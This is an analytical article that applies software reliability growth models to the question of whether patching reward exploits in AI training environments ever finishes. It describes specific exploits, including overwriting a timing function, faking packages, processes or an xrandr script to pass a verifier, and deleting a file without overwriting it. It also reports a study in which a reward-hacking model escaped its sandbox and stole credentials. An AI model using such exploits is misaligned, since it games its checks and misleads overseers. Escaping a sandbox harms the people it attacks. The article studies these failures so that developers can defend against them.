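# Software reliability growth models and whether patching reward exploits converges

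## Patching reward exploits and the argument that it must end

Software reliability growth models are statistical models of how a program fails less often as engineers find and fix its faults. Engineers have fitted them to test records since the early 1970s, mainly to judge how much more testing a program needs and how reliably it will run afterwards. AI developers now face a similar problem. They train AI models on tasks that a program scores automatically, the models find ways to get the score without doing the task, and the developers patch these exploits one at a time. Whether the patching ever ends depends on how many exploits there are, whether fixing one creates another, and who is looking for them. Software engineers have asked similar questions about faults in ordinary programs for half a century.

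### Environments, verifiers and exploits

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward can differ from what the designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising results, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and may therefore hide things under tables.

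The environment is the task, workspace and scoring in which a model trains or takes a test. The verifier is the part that determines how much reward an attempt earns, and may be a set of automatic tests or another model acting as judge. A reward exploit is a way to earn reward without doing the intended task, and researchers usually call using one "reward hacking". Some exploits satisfy the letter of the scoring rule, as the robot does. Others break a limit that the designers thought the environment imposed, for instance by editing the test file.

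Once a model has found an exploit, training can quickly make it more frequent. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model by a common method in which the model makes sixteen attempts at the same task. Training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average, in proportion to how many standard deviations above it they are. Suppose fifteen honest attempts at a hard task fail and score 0, while one exploit scores 1. The average is 1/16 and the exploit is nearly four standard deviations above it, so training strongly reinforces the exploit. If most of the honest attempts had succeeded, the exploit would have been much closer to the average and reinforced less. As a result, shortcuts overtake genuine attempts earliest on the hardest tasks, as Lu and colleagues observe.

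A patch is a change to the environment or verifier meant to stop one known exploit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case from KernelBench, a set of tasks that ask for fast programs for graphics processors. The verifier times the submitted program with an ordinary Python function. A model can overwrite that function so that it always returns zero, and the verifier then reports an infinite speed-up. A developer could patch this by checking that the timing function is intact. A structural fix is a redesign that removes a whole class of exploits, such as moving the timer into a separate process that the model cannot modify.

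Patching one exploit may do nothing about its neighbours. Another task that Zhong and colleagues examined asks for a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. A server has to take browser screenshots at three resolutions (1920×1080, 1280×720 and 800×600), and the model, working through a text terminal, must install and configure a display driver so that a standard utility, xrandr, lists all three. AI agents passed the verifier in three independent ways without setting up any display:

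- **Fake packages.** The agent builds software packages that bear the names of the required driver and utilities but contain nothing that works. The package manager lists them as installed.
- **Fake process.** The agent starts a dummy process whose name matches that of a running display server, and writes the marker files that make the start-up script look successful.
- **Fake program.** The agent replaces xrandr with a short script that prints the three resolutions.

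A developer who spots the false xrandr and adds a check that the utility is genuine has blocked one exploit and left two.

The display task is one of many that can be exploited. Zhong and colleagues audited 1,968 terminal tasks from five public collections and found 323 that leading models could pass by exploits without seeing the verifier's code. Many of the 323 had several distinct exploits. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a published dataset of such exploits, points out that they target the individual task rather than the scoring software that tasks share, so a single repair to the shared software will not stop them. The same tricks, such as replacing a system program, do recur from task to task.

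### Reliability growth models

Software engineers distinguish a fault, a defect in a program, from a failure, the wrong behaviour that appears when something triggers the defect. Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of testing or use. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, illustrates its usual decline with a 72-hour test record that has eleven failures in the first 24 hours and three in the last 24. A reliability growth model fits a falling curve to such a record and extends the curve forward. Engineers use it to predict how much more testing the program needs to reach a set objective and how reliable the program will be when testing stops.

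*The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) identifies a model that Hudson proposed in 1967 as a forerunner. In 1971 Jelinski and Moranda were developing models for a US Navy data system, when contractors often answered that "our software does not fail". Later users included AT&T, IBM and NASA. *Reliability Measurement* (Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues, 1992) reports that such measurements helped Motorola decide whether a release was good enough to ship.

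In reinforcement learning, the environment corresponds to the program under test, and the model in training is one of its testers. Reliability engineers who study AI mostly treat the AI system as the product instead. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) does this, and counts retraining the system as a repair. When the environment is the product, the model is a searcher, meaning anyone or anything that looks for faults or exploits. Other searchers include human testers, fuzzers (programs that bombard another program with generated inputs), and attackers hunting for vulnerabilities (software faults that an attacker can use).

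### Three senses of convergence

The claim that patching converges can mean three different things:

- no exploits remain;
- searchers stop finding new ones;
- the harm from those that remain falls below a set level.

If no exploits remain, the other two conditions also hold, but neither of them guarantees that no exploits remain. Suppose a developer has patched the false xrandr and the next thousand attempts at the display task are all honest. Searchers have stopped finding new exploits, but two remain. Now suppose the model uses the fake packages, but only once in ten thousand attempts. A developer may reasonably judge the harm to training negligible, even though an exploit remains and somebody has found it.

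Known exploits can also keep causing harm after new discoveries stop. One terminal task asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. The verifier runs inside a sealed container, where an overwritten file looks the same as one that was merely deleted. Zhong and colleagues conclude that no change to the verifier would let it distinguish the two, so deleting the file without overwriting it continues to work as an exploit.

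Measured harm can also fall while new exploits keep appearing. Developers often measure harm by the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts at an exploit that succeed. When Zhong and colleagues alternated attack and repair on KernelBench, a separate set of test attacks had stopped succeeding while their own attacker was still finding new exploits. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a related result, that scores levelled off early in 100 rounds of patching while the number of loopholes kept rising.

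Space Shuttle engineers treated two of these conditions separately. Before release, Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, required a prediction of fewer than one remaining failure and a predicted time to the next failure longer than the mission. For one version of the flight software, the predicted number of remaining failures fell below one only after 57 thirty-day periods of execution, more than four and a half years. For a different version, the predicted time to the next failure was well over the eight-day mission length at every amount of testing that Schneidewind plotted. Judging a program fit for a week-long flight can take much weaker evidence than judging it free of faults.

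Yet Schneidewind also assumed that a version which had run for years without a new failure report had no failures left. This is a tolerable working rule for software in round-the-clock use at several sites. Some AI developers now stop patching on similar grounds, with far less evidence. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a "hack agent" that probed the training environments while the developers repaired what it found, until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any of them. The agent had found many exploits that the developers had never seen in training, which is a good reason to use one. But its failure to find more is evidence only about the exploits that agent could find, and a different searcher may find others.

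### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting patching to end, in the sense that no exploits remain, goes as follows:

1. An environment contains finitely many exploits.
2. Each patch removes its target and creates no new exploit.
3. Searchers find every remaining exploit in reasonable time.
4. Developers notice every exploit that a searcher finds.

Therefore patching ends with no exploits left.

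If the environment starts with N exploits, k patches leave N − k, and N patches leave none. Developers get the chance to make each patch when an exploit is found and noticed. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise.

A developer who had to block exploits one at a time would never finish, even though the number of possible exploits is finite. It is finite because a model's output has a maximum length, which limits how many different attempts the model can make, but there are still far too many attempts to search. It makes more sense to count exploits by the weakness they use. Counted this way, the display task has three known exploits, and nobody has shown that these are the only ones.

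The premise about patches can fail in more than one way. A patch may block the false xrandr as one agent wrote it but let a reworded script through, or it may add a check that an agent can also fake. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary found a new exploit after the first repair in 247 of 293 cases, though the count does not separate exploits that the repair created from those that already existed. Honest solutions must also still pass after a patch, because a verifier that rejected every attempt would have no exploits but would be useless for training.

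A model that finds an exploit in training collects the reward whether or not anyone notices. Bercovich and colleagues had a language model judge records of exploits and of honest work, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest records. The judge caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 44% when it saw only the agent's actions and their results. The researchers had told these agents to look for exploits, so the reasoning was probably franker than developers can count on in ordinary training.

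Traditional growth models make a similarly optimistic assumption, that a program's reliability approaches 1 as testing continues indefinitely. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) warns that this may not hold for AI systems, and cites an alternative model by Bastani and Chen in which one stream of failures becomes less frequent with testing while another continues at a constant rate. In an environment like the file-destruction task, which has an exploit that no patch to the verifier can remove, the failure rate would likewise stay above zero.

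Weaker premises suffice if the goal is only to keep the harm below a set level. It is enough for searchers to find the exploits that account for most of the unearned reward, and for developers to notice and repair them. Any number of rare exploits can remain, as long as they stay rare.

### What depends on the argument

Exploits that survive in training can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader,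 so an ordinary check could easily have missed the problem. Qi and colleagues say that reward hacking is very hard to remove from large training runs and will probably get harder as models get smarter. Anthropic has given the same warning and has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour.

If the four premises hold, it is a sign of success when exploits stop appearing in a training run after enough patches. If they do not, the model may only have not yet found the remaining exploits, or it may have found them without anyone noticing. In a run that Lu and colleagues recorded with no countermeasures in place, for example, the model showed little cheating for the first 50 of 160 training steps. Cheating then surged, passing the researchers' threshold at step 72, and made up about two thirds of all attempts in the last ten steps. On 120 separate, unpatched tasks,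 the model used exploits in none of its attempts before the run and in 83% of them after it.

Lu and colleagues had built the training environments to be exploitable and had shown the model examples of exploits beforehand, so this run doesn't show how often an absence of observed exploits is misleading in ordinary training. But the 120 tasks stayed the same, and only the model searching them for exploits changed. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability no longer holds once the model, its data or its tools change, and a model in training changes at every step.

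## Models that assume a fixed number of equal faults

The oldest growth models assume all four premises. They therefore predict how quickly discoveries would become less frequent during patching, and how long the last few would take, if the argument were sound. Engineers have also used them to estimate how many faults remain, based on those found so far.

### The Jelinski–Moranda model

Jelinski and Moranda's model, published in 1972, starts with a program that contains N faults. Testing triggers each of them at the same rate φ, so in a short stretch of h hours each fault has a chance of about φh of causing a failure. After each failure, engineers remove the fault at once and testing resumes. While k faults remain, the program as a whole fails at rate kφ. Before the i-th failure, engineers have removed i − 1 faults and N − i + 1 remain, so the failure rate is

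λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1).

The wait for the i-th failure follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λᵢ. Each repair lowers the failure rate λᵢ by the same amount, φ.

Take a program with N = 50 and φ = 0.02 per hour, so that any particular fault takes 50 hours to appear on average. At the start, the program fails about once an hour. After 45 repairs the failure rate is down to 0.1 per hour, and the next failure takes 10 hours on average. The four after that take 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 hours. Adding up all fifty average waits gives

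(1/φ)(1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 225 hours.

The first 45 faults take about 111 of those hours to find and the last five take about 114, so engineers who have found 90% of the faults still have about half the total time to go.

The actual time varies around this average with a standard deviation of 64 hours. The probability that no fault remains after t hours is (1 − e^(−φt))^N, which is only 57% at 225 hours. The engineers would have to test for about 344 hours to reach 95%.

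The average time to find every fault depends much more on the rate φ than on the number N. Doubling N from 50 to 100 adds only 34 hours, because testing searches for all the faults at once. Halving φ doubles the average time. If reward exploits behaved like this, the time needed to find them all would depend mainly on how rarely a model finds each one.

### Goel–Okumoto and Musa

By time t, testing has triggered any given fault with probability 1 − e^(−φt), so the expected number of faults found is N(1 − e^(−φt)). Goel and Okumoto arrived at the same curve in 1979 from a slightly different assumption: the expected number of failures in a short interval is proportional to the expected number of undetected faults. If m(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, a is the expected total and b is the constant of proportionality, then

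dm/dt = b(a − m), which gives m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

The failure intensity is the slope of this curve, abe^(−bt). With a = 50 and b = 0.02, the expected count is 44.6 after 111 hours and 49.4 after 225.

The Jelinski-Moranda model fixes the number of faults, and its failure rate drops only when a fault is repaired. The Goel-Okumoto model treats that number as random, with mean *a*, and its failure intensity declines smoothly with time, regardless of what testing has found. The difference hardly matters in practice. Van Pul shows in *A General Introduction to Software Reliability* that no single record of failures can distinguish the two models, because for any given total number of faults they assign the same probabilities to the failure times.

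Musa's basic execution-time model, from 1975, has the same form, according to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002). Musa's main change was to measure t in processor time. Earlier models used calendar time, which makes a week with little testing look like an improvement in the program. According to Lyu, the change simplified the modelling and improved its predictions.

When processor time is unavailable, Lyu accepts substitutes such as the number of test cases run. For a reinforcement-learning environment, the natural unit is the attempt. Suppose each of the three known exploits in the virtual-display task appeared on average once in 10,000 attempts. Finding all three would take an average of 10,000 × (1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or about 18,300 attempts, and 10,000 of those would come after the second exploit was found.

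### What the assumptions contribute to the argument

These models share five assumptions, and each supports part of the case that patching must end.

- The program starts with a fixed number of faults. This corresponds to the premise that an environment contains finitely many exploits.
- All faults have the same rate. This supports the premise that searchers find every exploit in reasonable time, since no fault is harder to find than the rest. In real programs some faults appear far more often than others.
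- Repair is perfect and immediate. Perfect repair corresponds to the premise that each patch removes its target and creates no new exploit. Immediate repair also requires developers to notice every exploit that a searcher finds.
- Testing resembles later use. This too supports the premise about searchers, because a fault keeps its rate φ only while people go on using the program in the same way.
- Failures are independent. One fault neither hides another nor brings it to light, so the search for each proceeds at its own steady rate. This again supports the premise about searchers.

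*Methods and problems of software reliability estimation* (Karanta, 2006) notes that the assumption about repair has drawn the most criticism. *Reliability Models* (Tian, 2023) adds that it is not feasible to immediately remove defects that customers find, and that real testing follows a planned structure, whereas the models imply random inputs.

Delay in repair is the easiest of these problems to handle. Van Pul notes that engineers can still use the models if they count repeated failures from the same fault only once. A developer who patches an environment weekly could record only the first appearance of each exploit. An exploit that nobody notices is a worse problem because it never enters the record. The curve of known exploits can then flatten while the model being trained is still using that exploit.

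### Estimating the number of faults

Nobody knows N in advance, so engineers estimate it from the times between failures. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the values of N and φ that make the observed times most probable. Write t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the waits before each of the n failures so far. For any candidate N, the best value of φ is

n / [N t₁ + (N − 1) t₂ + … + (N − n + 1) tₙ].

For a given N, the best φ is the number of failures divided by the total exposure in fault-hours, where ten faults present for two hours count as twenty. A computer then compares candidate values of N, each with its best φ.

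The only evidence about N is the lengthening of the waits. If the waits do not lengthen, the best-fitting failure rate is constant, as it would be if the supply of faults were inexhaustible, and the estimate of N is infinite. Berchenko (2026), in *Nuisance structure and the detection boundary for population size*, gives a short proof of the exact condition. The estimate is finite only if

[0·t₁ + 1·t₂ + … + (n − 1)·tₙ] / [t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ] > (n − 1)/2.

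The left side is the average number of faults already repaired, weighted by the testing time spent at each number. It exceeds the plain average on the right when later waits tend to be longer, that is, when a straight line fitted to the waits in order slopes upwards.

Littlewood and Sofer explain in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model* why the estimate of N is so unstable. On a graph of failure rate against the number of faults repaired, the model is a straight line that starts at height Nφ and falls to zero at N. The data usually cover only the left part of the line, so they determine its starting height fairly well. But the estimate of N is where the line meets the horizontal axis, and a small error in the slope can move that point a long way.

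The 72-hour test record that Lyu prints shows how far it can move. Fitting the Jelinski–Moranda model to the record after successive failures gives these estimates:

| Failures so far | Estimated total faults | Estimated faults remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | infinite | infinite |
| 16 | about 370 | about 350 |
| 20 | 49 | 29 |
| 22 | 38 | 16 |
| 24 | 29 | 5 |

Between the 20th and 24th failures, engineers would have removed four faults and seen the estimated number remaining fall by 24. The last two waits, of 7.2 and 10.7 hours, are the longest in the record and account for much of the drop.

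Estimates of the number of remaining faults can also settle too low. Littlewood and Sofer examined failure records that Musa had collected from real projects under careful supervision. For the program System 3, the estimate reached zero at the 25th failure and stayed there through the 38th, although the program kept failing. For System 40, it stayed at zero from the 76th failure to the 99th, after many earlier estimates had been infinite. For System 5, the estimates were infinite for the first 150 failures. In almost every record they analysed, the model predicted better reliability than the program later showed.

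Some of this optimism comes from the estimation method. Littlewood and Sofer averaged over many plausible values of the starting failure rate and φ instead of using the single most probable pair. This gave better predictions on every record they analysed, but most were still too optimistic. They attribute the remaining error to the assumption of equal faults.

Even if every assumption of the model were true, a short record would say little about N. Berchenko calculates that about N^(2/3) failures must occur before the data can begin to distinguish a finite supply of faults from an inexhaustible one. Each repair lowers the failure rate by only 1/N of its starting value, and after m failures the strength of the evidence for a decline is roughly

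h = m^(3/2) / (√12 · N).

When the number of observed failures, m, is small compared with the number of faults, N, the probability of an infinite estimate is close to the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −h. For a program with 1,000 faults, the chance is about 39% after 100 failures and 21% after 200.

If the supply of exploits were inexhaustible, h would be zero, but the formula would still give a finite estimate about half the time. A finite estimate from a short record is therefore poor evidence that the supply is finite.

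Estimation is even harder if testing effort may have changed, because a gradual fall in effort lengthens the waits between failures much as a shrinking supply of faults does. Berchenko shows that when engineers must also estimate a steady drift in effort, the number of failures needed grows as N^(4/5). For 1,000 faults, N^(4/5) is about 250, compared with 100 for N^(2/3). Developers who patch environments face this problem because training changes how often a model tries anything resembling an exploit.

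### Fitting the past and predicting the end

A model can fit past failure data closely and still predict badly. Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models using defects data*, tested eight models on fifty sets of failure data, 22 from system testing of industrial software, 10 from industrial software in use, and 18 from open-source projects. They fitted each model to the first two thirds of a data set and compared its forecast with the last third. They called a fit good if R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was above 0.9. They called a forecast correct if the predicted number of defects at the end of the data set was within 10% of the actual number.

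The table adds up their results. The two right-hand columns count the records that a model both fit well and forecast correctly.

| Model | Could be fitted at all (of 50) | Good fit and correct forecast, industrial (of 32) | Good fit and correct forecast, open source (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection S-shaped | 49 | 14 | 7 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 50 | 17 | 1 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 47 | 9 | 6 |
| Logistic | 44 | 10 | 5 |
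| Gompertz | 33 | 5 | 8 |
| Yamada exponential | 41 | 5 | 6 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 45 | 5 | 1 |
| Generalized Goel | 27 | 1 | 2 |

The Goel–Okumoto model could be fitted to 47 of the records, but it both fit well and forecast correctly on only 15. The inflection S-shaped model, which allows for a slow start while testers learn the program, did best overall, with 21. No model was reliable across all three kinds of data, and Ullah and colleagues warn that a good fit does not guarantee a good prediction.

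A good fit is a weak test because a cumulative count of defects can only rise, and many rising curves will pass close to it. A good fit also doesn't confirm that faults are equal. Lyu shows that the exponential curve is a first approximation to every model with a finite number of faults, whatever their individual rates. Shape of Code's *Estimating the number of distinct faults in a program* (2018) argues that the dates on which people first discover faults contain too little information to choose between these models. A later post, *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), concludes that the Jelinski–Moranda model does not match the available data and is popular because it is simple.

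The fifty-record comparison is a fairer test of prediction, but only up to the end of each record. A forecast was correct if it predicted how many defects people would report by then. The comparison could not check forecasts of the total, because nobody knew how many faults remained in the software. In the Musa–Okumoto model, which did best on the industrial data, the expected number of failures keeps rising without limit, though ever more slowly. On the open-source data, the model tended to overestimate and was correct only once. Neither result shows whether the number of faults was finite. Such forecasts could help a developer plan the next few weeks of patching, but they cannot establish that patching will eventually leave no exploits.

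Littlewood and Sofer considered the estimates of remaining faults so poor that debating their usefulness was academic. They argued that, for predicting reliability, models that work directly with the failure rate deserve equal standing with models that count faults. For reward exploits, this would mean forecasting how often an AI model will earn reward without doing the task, instead of how many exploits remain.

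## Faults that differ in how often they appear

In real programs, one fault may cause a failure every year or two and another only once in thousands of years. Ed Adams at IBM published the best-known measurements of this in 1984. He wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet affected them. Doing so spares customers some failures, but preparing, distributing and installing fixes costs money, and a fix can contain mistakes of its own.

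### Adams's study of IBM products

Adams examined several years of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products, including the MVS operating system, and traced each failure to its origin. Adams treated failures as random events in running time and estimated how the faults were distributed across failure rates. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, summarise the results in eight classes. The table gives their averages over the nine products.

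| Average years of use before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A product installed at a thousand sites accumulates 5,000 years of use in five years, so a fault in the rarest class would turn up about once in that time, at a single site.

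The two rarest classes contain 61.6% of the faults but account for 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent classes account for 53.7% of the failures with 1.4% of the faults. The pattern hardly varied between products, and the rarest class held between 31% and 35% of the faults in every one. These figures cover only faults that a customer had already run into, so very rare faults presumably made up an even larger share of those still in the programs.

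Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from removing a small number of frequent faults, which customers found early in a product's life. Once a product had hundreds of months of use, a typical customer did better to leave most newly found faults alone until they caused trouble. The same reasoning applies to patching an exploit that a model uses once in a million attempts, as long as training does not make the exploit more common.

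To see what this spread of rates does to a repair programme, suppose a program starts with 1,000 faults in Adams's proportions, and engineers perfectly repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. The expected results are:

| Total years of use | Faults repaired | Faults remaining | Failures per year of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 46 | 954 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 191 | 809 | 1.0 |
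| 1,000 | 551 | 449 | 0.2 |

After 100 years of total use, such as one year at each of 100 sites, the failure intensity has dropped by 88%, but 81% of the faults remain.

Cobb and Mills used Adams's data to argue for usage testing, which runs a program on inputs drawn at random from its expected use. Such tests find faults in proportion to how often users would meet them. Cobb and Mills criticise coverage testing, which exercises every path through the program and, in their account, is as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one. They calculate that usage testing is 21 times as effective as coverage testing at lengthening the average time between failures. However, usage testing mostly exercises the few frequent faults and rarely reaches the others, which is a drawback for someone who wants no faults left.

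### Littlewood's model

Three years before Adams's study appeared, Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, rejected the assumption that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate and gave each fault its own rate. Nobody knows a fault's rate before finding it, so the model describes the rates with a probability distribution. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, whose density at rate λ is proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−βλ) and whose average is α/β. The smaller α is, the more unequal the faults' rates are.

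A fault of rate λ survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−λt). Frequent faults rarely survive, so those still in the program are mostly rare ones. Multiplying the density by e^(−λt) gives λ^(α−1)e^(−(β+t)λ), which is another gamma distribution with β + t in place of β. The average rate of the surviving faults is therefore α/(β + t). If engineers have repaired k of the N faults by time t, the program's failure rate is

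(N − k) · α/(β + t).

Each repair lowers this rate by α/(β + t), an amount that shrinks as testing goes on. Unlike in the Jelinski–Moranda model, the rate also falls while the program runs without failing, because each hour without a failure is evidence that the remaining faults are rare.

The difference is large even for a small program. The previous section followed a program with 50 faults, each with a rate of 0.02 per hour. Compare it with a program of 50 faults whose rates average 0.02 but vary widely, with α = 0.5 and β = 25 hours. Both programs start by failing once an hour on average. After 111 hours of testing and repair, the expected state of each is:

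| | Equal faults | Unequal faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faults remaining | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Failures per hour | 0.109 | 0.079 |

The program with unequal faults fails less often, although it has four times as many faults left. An engineer who looked only at the failure rate would judge it closer to finished. The expected number of faults remaining drops to one after 196 hours when the faults are equal, but takes about 62,500 hours, or seven years of continuous running, when they are unequal.

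Repairing the frequent faults makes the failure rate drop steeply at first. A straight line drawn through that drop reaches zero too soon, so the equal-fault model underestimates how many faults remain. This probably explains much of the optimism that Littlewood and Sofer found in the model's predictions when they fitted it to real records.

Test records show the diminishing returns that Littlewood's model predicts. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyses failures from the testing of a command and control system. After the 40th failure, at 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After the 130th, at 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. These figures come from one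 program and one estimation method, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing the same pattern in their other work.

Unequal faults also make it hard to judge an individual repair. Littlewood (1996) points out in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* that engineers who have successfully fixed a fault still do not know how large it was, so they cannot tell how much the program has improved. A developer who patches an exploit after seeing it once has the same difficulty, because the model might have gone on to use it in every tenth attempt or never again.

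### Models in which failures never stop

If a program has enough rare faults, its failure record may look as though the supply were endless, and some growth models describe exactly that. Karanta distinguishes finite-failure models, in which the expected number of failures approaches a limit, from infinite-failure models, in which it grows without bound. The Goel–Okumoto model is finite-failure, with the limit a. The best-known infinite-failure model is the logarithmic one that Musa and Okumoto published in 1984:

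m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt).

Here λ₀ is the failure intensity at the start of testing and θ determines how quickly it declines. The intensity at time t is the slope of the curve, λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt), which is the same as λ₀e^(−θm). Each expected failure therefore lowers the intensity by a fixed percentage, about 1.3% if θ is 0.0135, so the intensity never reaches zero.

Duane proposed another infinite-failure model for hardware in the 1960s, and software engineers later borrowed it. In this power-law model,

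m(t) = ct^b, with b between 0 and 1,

and the intensity is cbt^(b−1). If b is ½, finding twice as many faults takes four times as much testing. The Musa–Okumoto count eventually grows more slowly than this, because late in testing each tenfold increase in running time adds the same number of failures, ln(10)/θ. As Littlewood and Sofer observe, models of Duane's kind let reliability improve continuously and do not specify what each repair does. They describe the shape of a failure record without assuming anything about a stock of faults.

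Early data often cannot show whether a finite-failure or an infinite-failure model is right. Take a Goel–Okumoto curve with a = 100 and b = 0.01, and a Musa–Okumoto curve with λ₀ = 1 and θ = 0.0135. Both start at one failure per unit of time, and they predict these totals:

| Time | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 38 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 |
| 200 | 86 | 97 |
| 400 | 98 | 138 |
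| 1,000 | 100 | 198 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 364 |

Up to t = 100, the two curves never differ by more than about 1.2 failures. A count of 63 would vary by about 8 in either direction by chance, so no analysis of the record could tell the curves apart. An engineer who stopped there would expect 37 more failures in total under Goel–Okumoto, but 135 more by t = 1,000 under Musa–Okumoto, and others after that.

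Testing for four times as long would usually settle which of these two curves was closer, but it would not show that the supply of faults was infinite. The program with 1,000 faults in Adams's proportions yields 46 of them in 10 years of use, 191 in 100 years and 551 in 1,000 years. These counts show no sign of levelling off, even though the supply is finite. A developer who keeps finding new exploits, ever more slowly, may likewise be working through a finite stock whose rarest members are very rare. Even if an environment contains finitely many exploits, knowing this could be of little help in planning when to stop.

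### A worst-case bound for any mixture of rates

Nobody can know the rates of undiscovered faults, but engineers can put an upper limit on how often those faults are expected to cause failures. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, derived a ceiling on the expected failure intensity that depends only on the initial number of faults and the amount of testing.

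Consider one fault of rate λ. It survives testing up to time t with probability e^(−λt), and if it survives it causes failures at rate λ. Its expected contribution to the failure intensity at time t is therefore

λe^(−λt).

This is small when λ is large, because testing has almost certainly exposed the fault already. It is also small when λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. To find the worst case in between, differentiate with respect to λ, which gives e^(−λt)(1 − λt). This is zero when λ = 1/t, so the most harmful fault is one that appears on average once in the testing time so far. Substituting λ = 1/t gives a maximum contribution of 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No fault can exceed this, so N faults together contribute at most

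N/(et).

If a program starts with 100 faults, its failure rate after 10,000 runs is at most 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or 0.0037 failures per run (about one failure in 270 runs).

The ceiling applies to an average, and a particular program can do worse. Suppose all 100 faults have the worst possible rate, one in 10,000 runs. Each survives the testing with probability 1/e, or 37%, so about 37 remain, give or take five. The true failure intensity would seldom be above 0.0047 per run. The ceiling also implies little about the number of faults left, since more than a third remain in this example.

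The bound requires an estimate of N. It also relies on all the assumptions of the equal-fault models except equal rates: faults are independent, the pattern of use doesn't change, and engineers repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) shows how to relax the last assumption. If a fault causes d failures on average before engineers repair it, the bound rises to Nd/(et).

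That correction is useful because developers often overlook exploits. In the experiment by Bercovich and colleagues, the judge that read only agents' actions caught 44% of the exploits. If each use of an exploit had an independent 44% chance of detection, d would be about 2.3, and the ceiling in the example would rise from 0.0037 to 0.0084. But a judge that misses an exploit once may well miss it every time, in which case developers would never patch it and no finite d would be large enough.

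The bound can be very pessimistic. For a 90% chance of running for a year without a failure, a program with N initial faults may need as much as 10N/e years of prior use and repair, which is 368 years for 100 faults. In the example based on Adams's data, the bound after 100 years of use is 3.7 failures per year, while the expected rate is 1.0. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the logarithms of the failure rates follow a normal distribution.

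The bound also gives a minimum for the number of faults a program started with. If the program still fails at rate r after testing for time t, it must have started with at least about e·r·t faults. For Littlewood and Strigini's command and control system, r·t was about 70 after the 130th failure, which implies at least 190 initial faults. Testers had repaired at most 130, so at least about 60 would have remained. This figure is rough because r is an estimate, but it is a minimum, and the true number could be far higher.

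### The K/t law

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) independently reached a similar limit in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software*. They had presented it in May 1996, seven months before Bishop and Bloomfield's paper appeared. Their derivation uses ideas from thermodynamics, but the limit has a simple explanation. If the failure intensity only falls, its value at time t cannot be higher than its average up to t, which is the number of faults found so far divided by t. The intensity is therefore at most K/t, for some K smaller than the initial number of faults. Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling has the same form, with K equal to N/e.

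Brady and colleagues went further and argued that in large systems the intensity stays close to K/t over a wide range of testing times. This happens when the faults are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with as many that appear between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 runs as between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. The density of faults at rate λ is then K/λ. Adding up their expected contributions gives

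∫ λ · (K/λ) · e^(−λt) dλ = K/t.

At any moment, most failures come from faults with rates around 1/t or a little below. Testing gradually removes these, and rarer faults then account for most failures. A program that follows this law needs ten times as much testing to become ten times as reliable. The Musa–Okumoto model follows the same law late in testing, with K equal to 1/θ.

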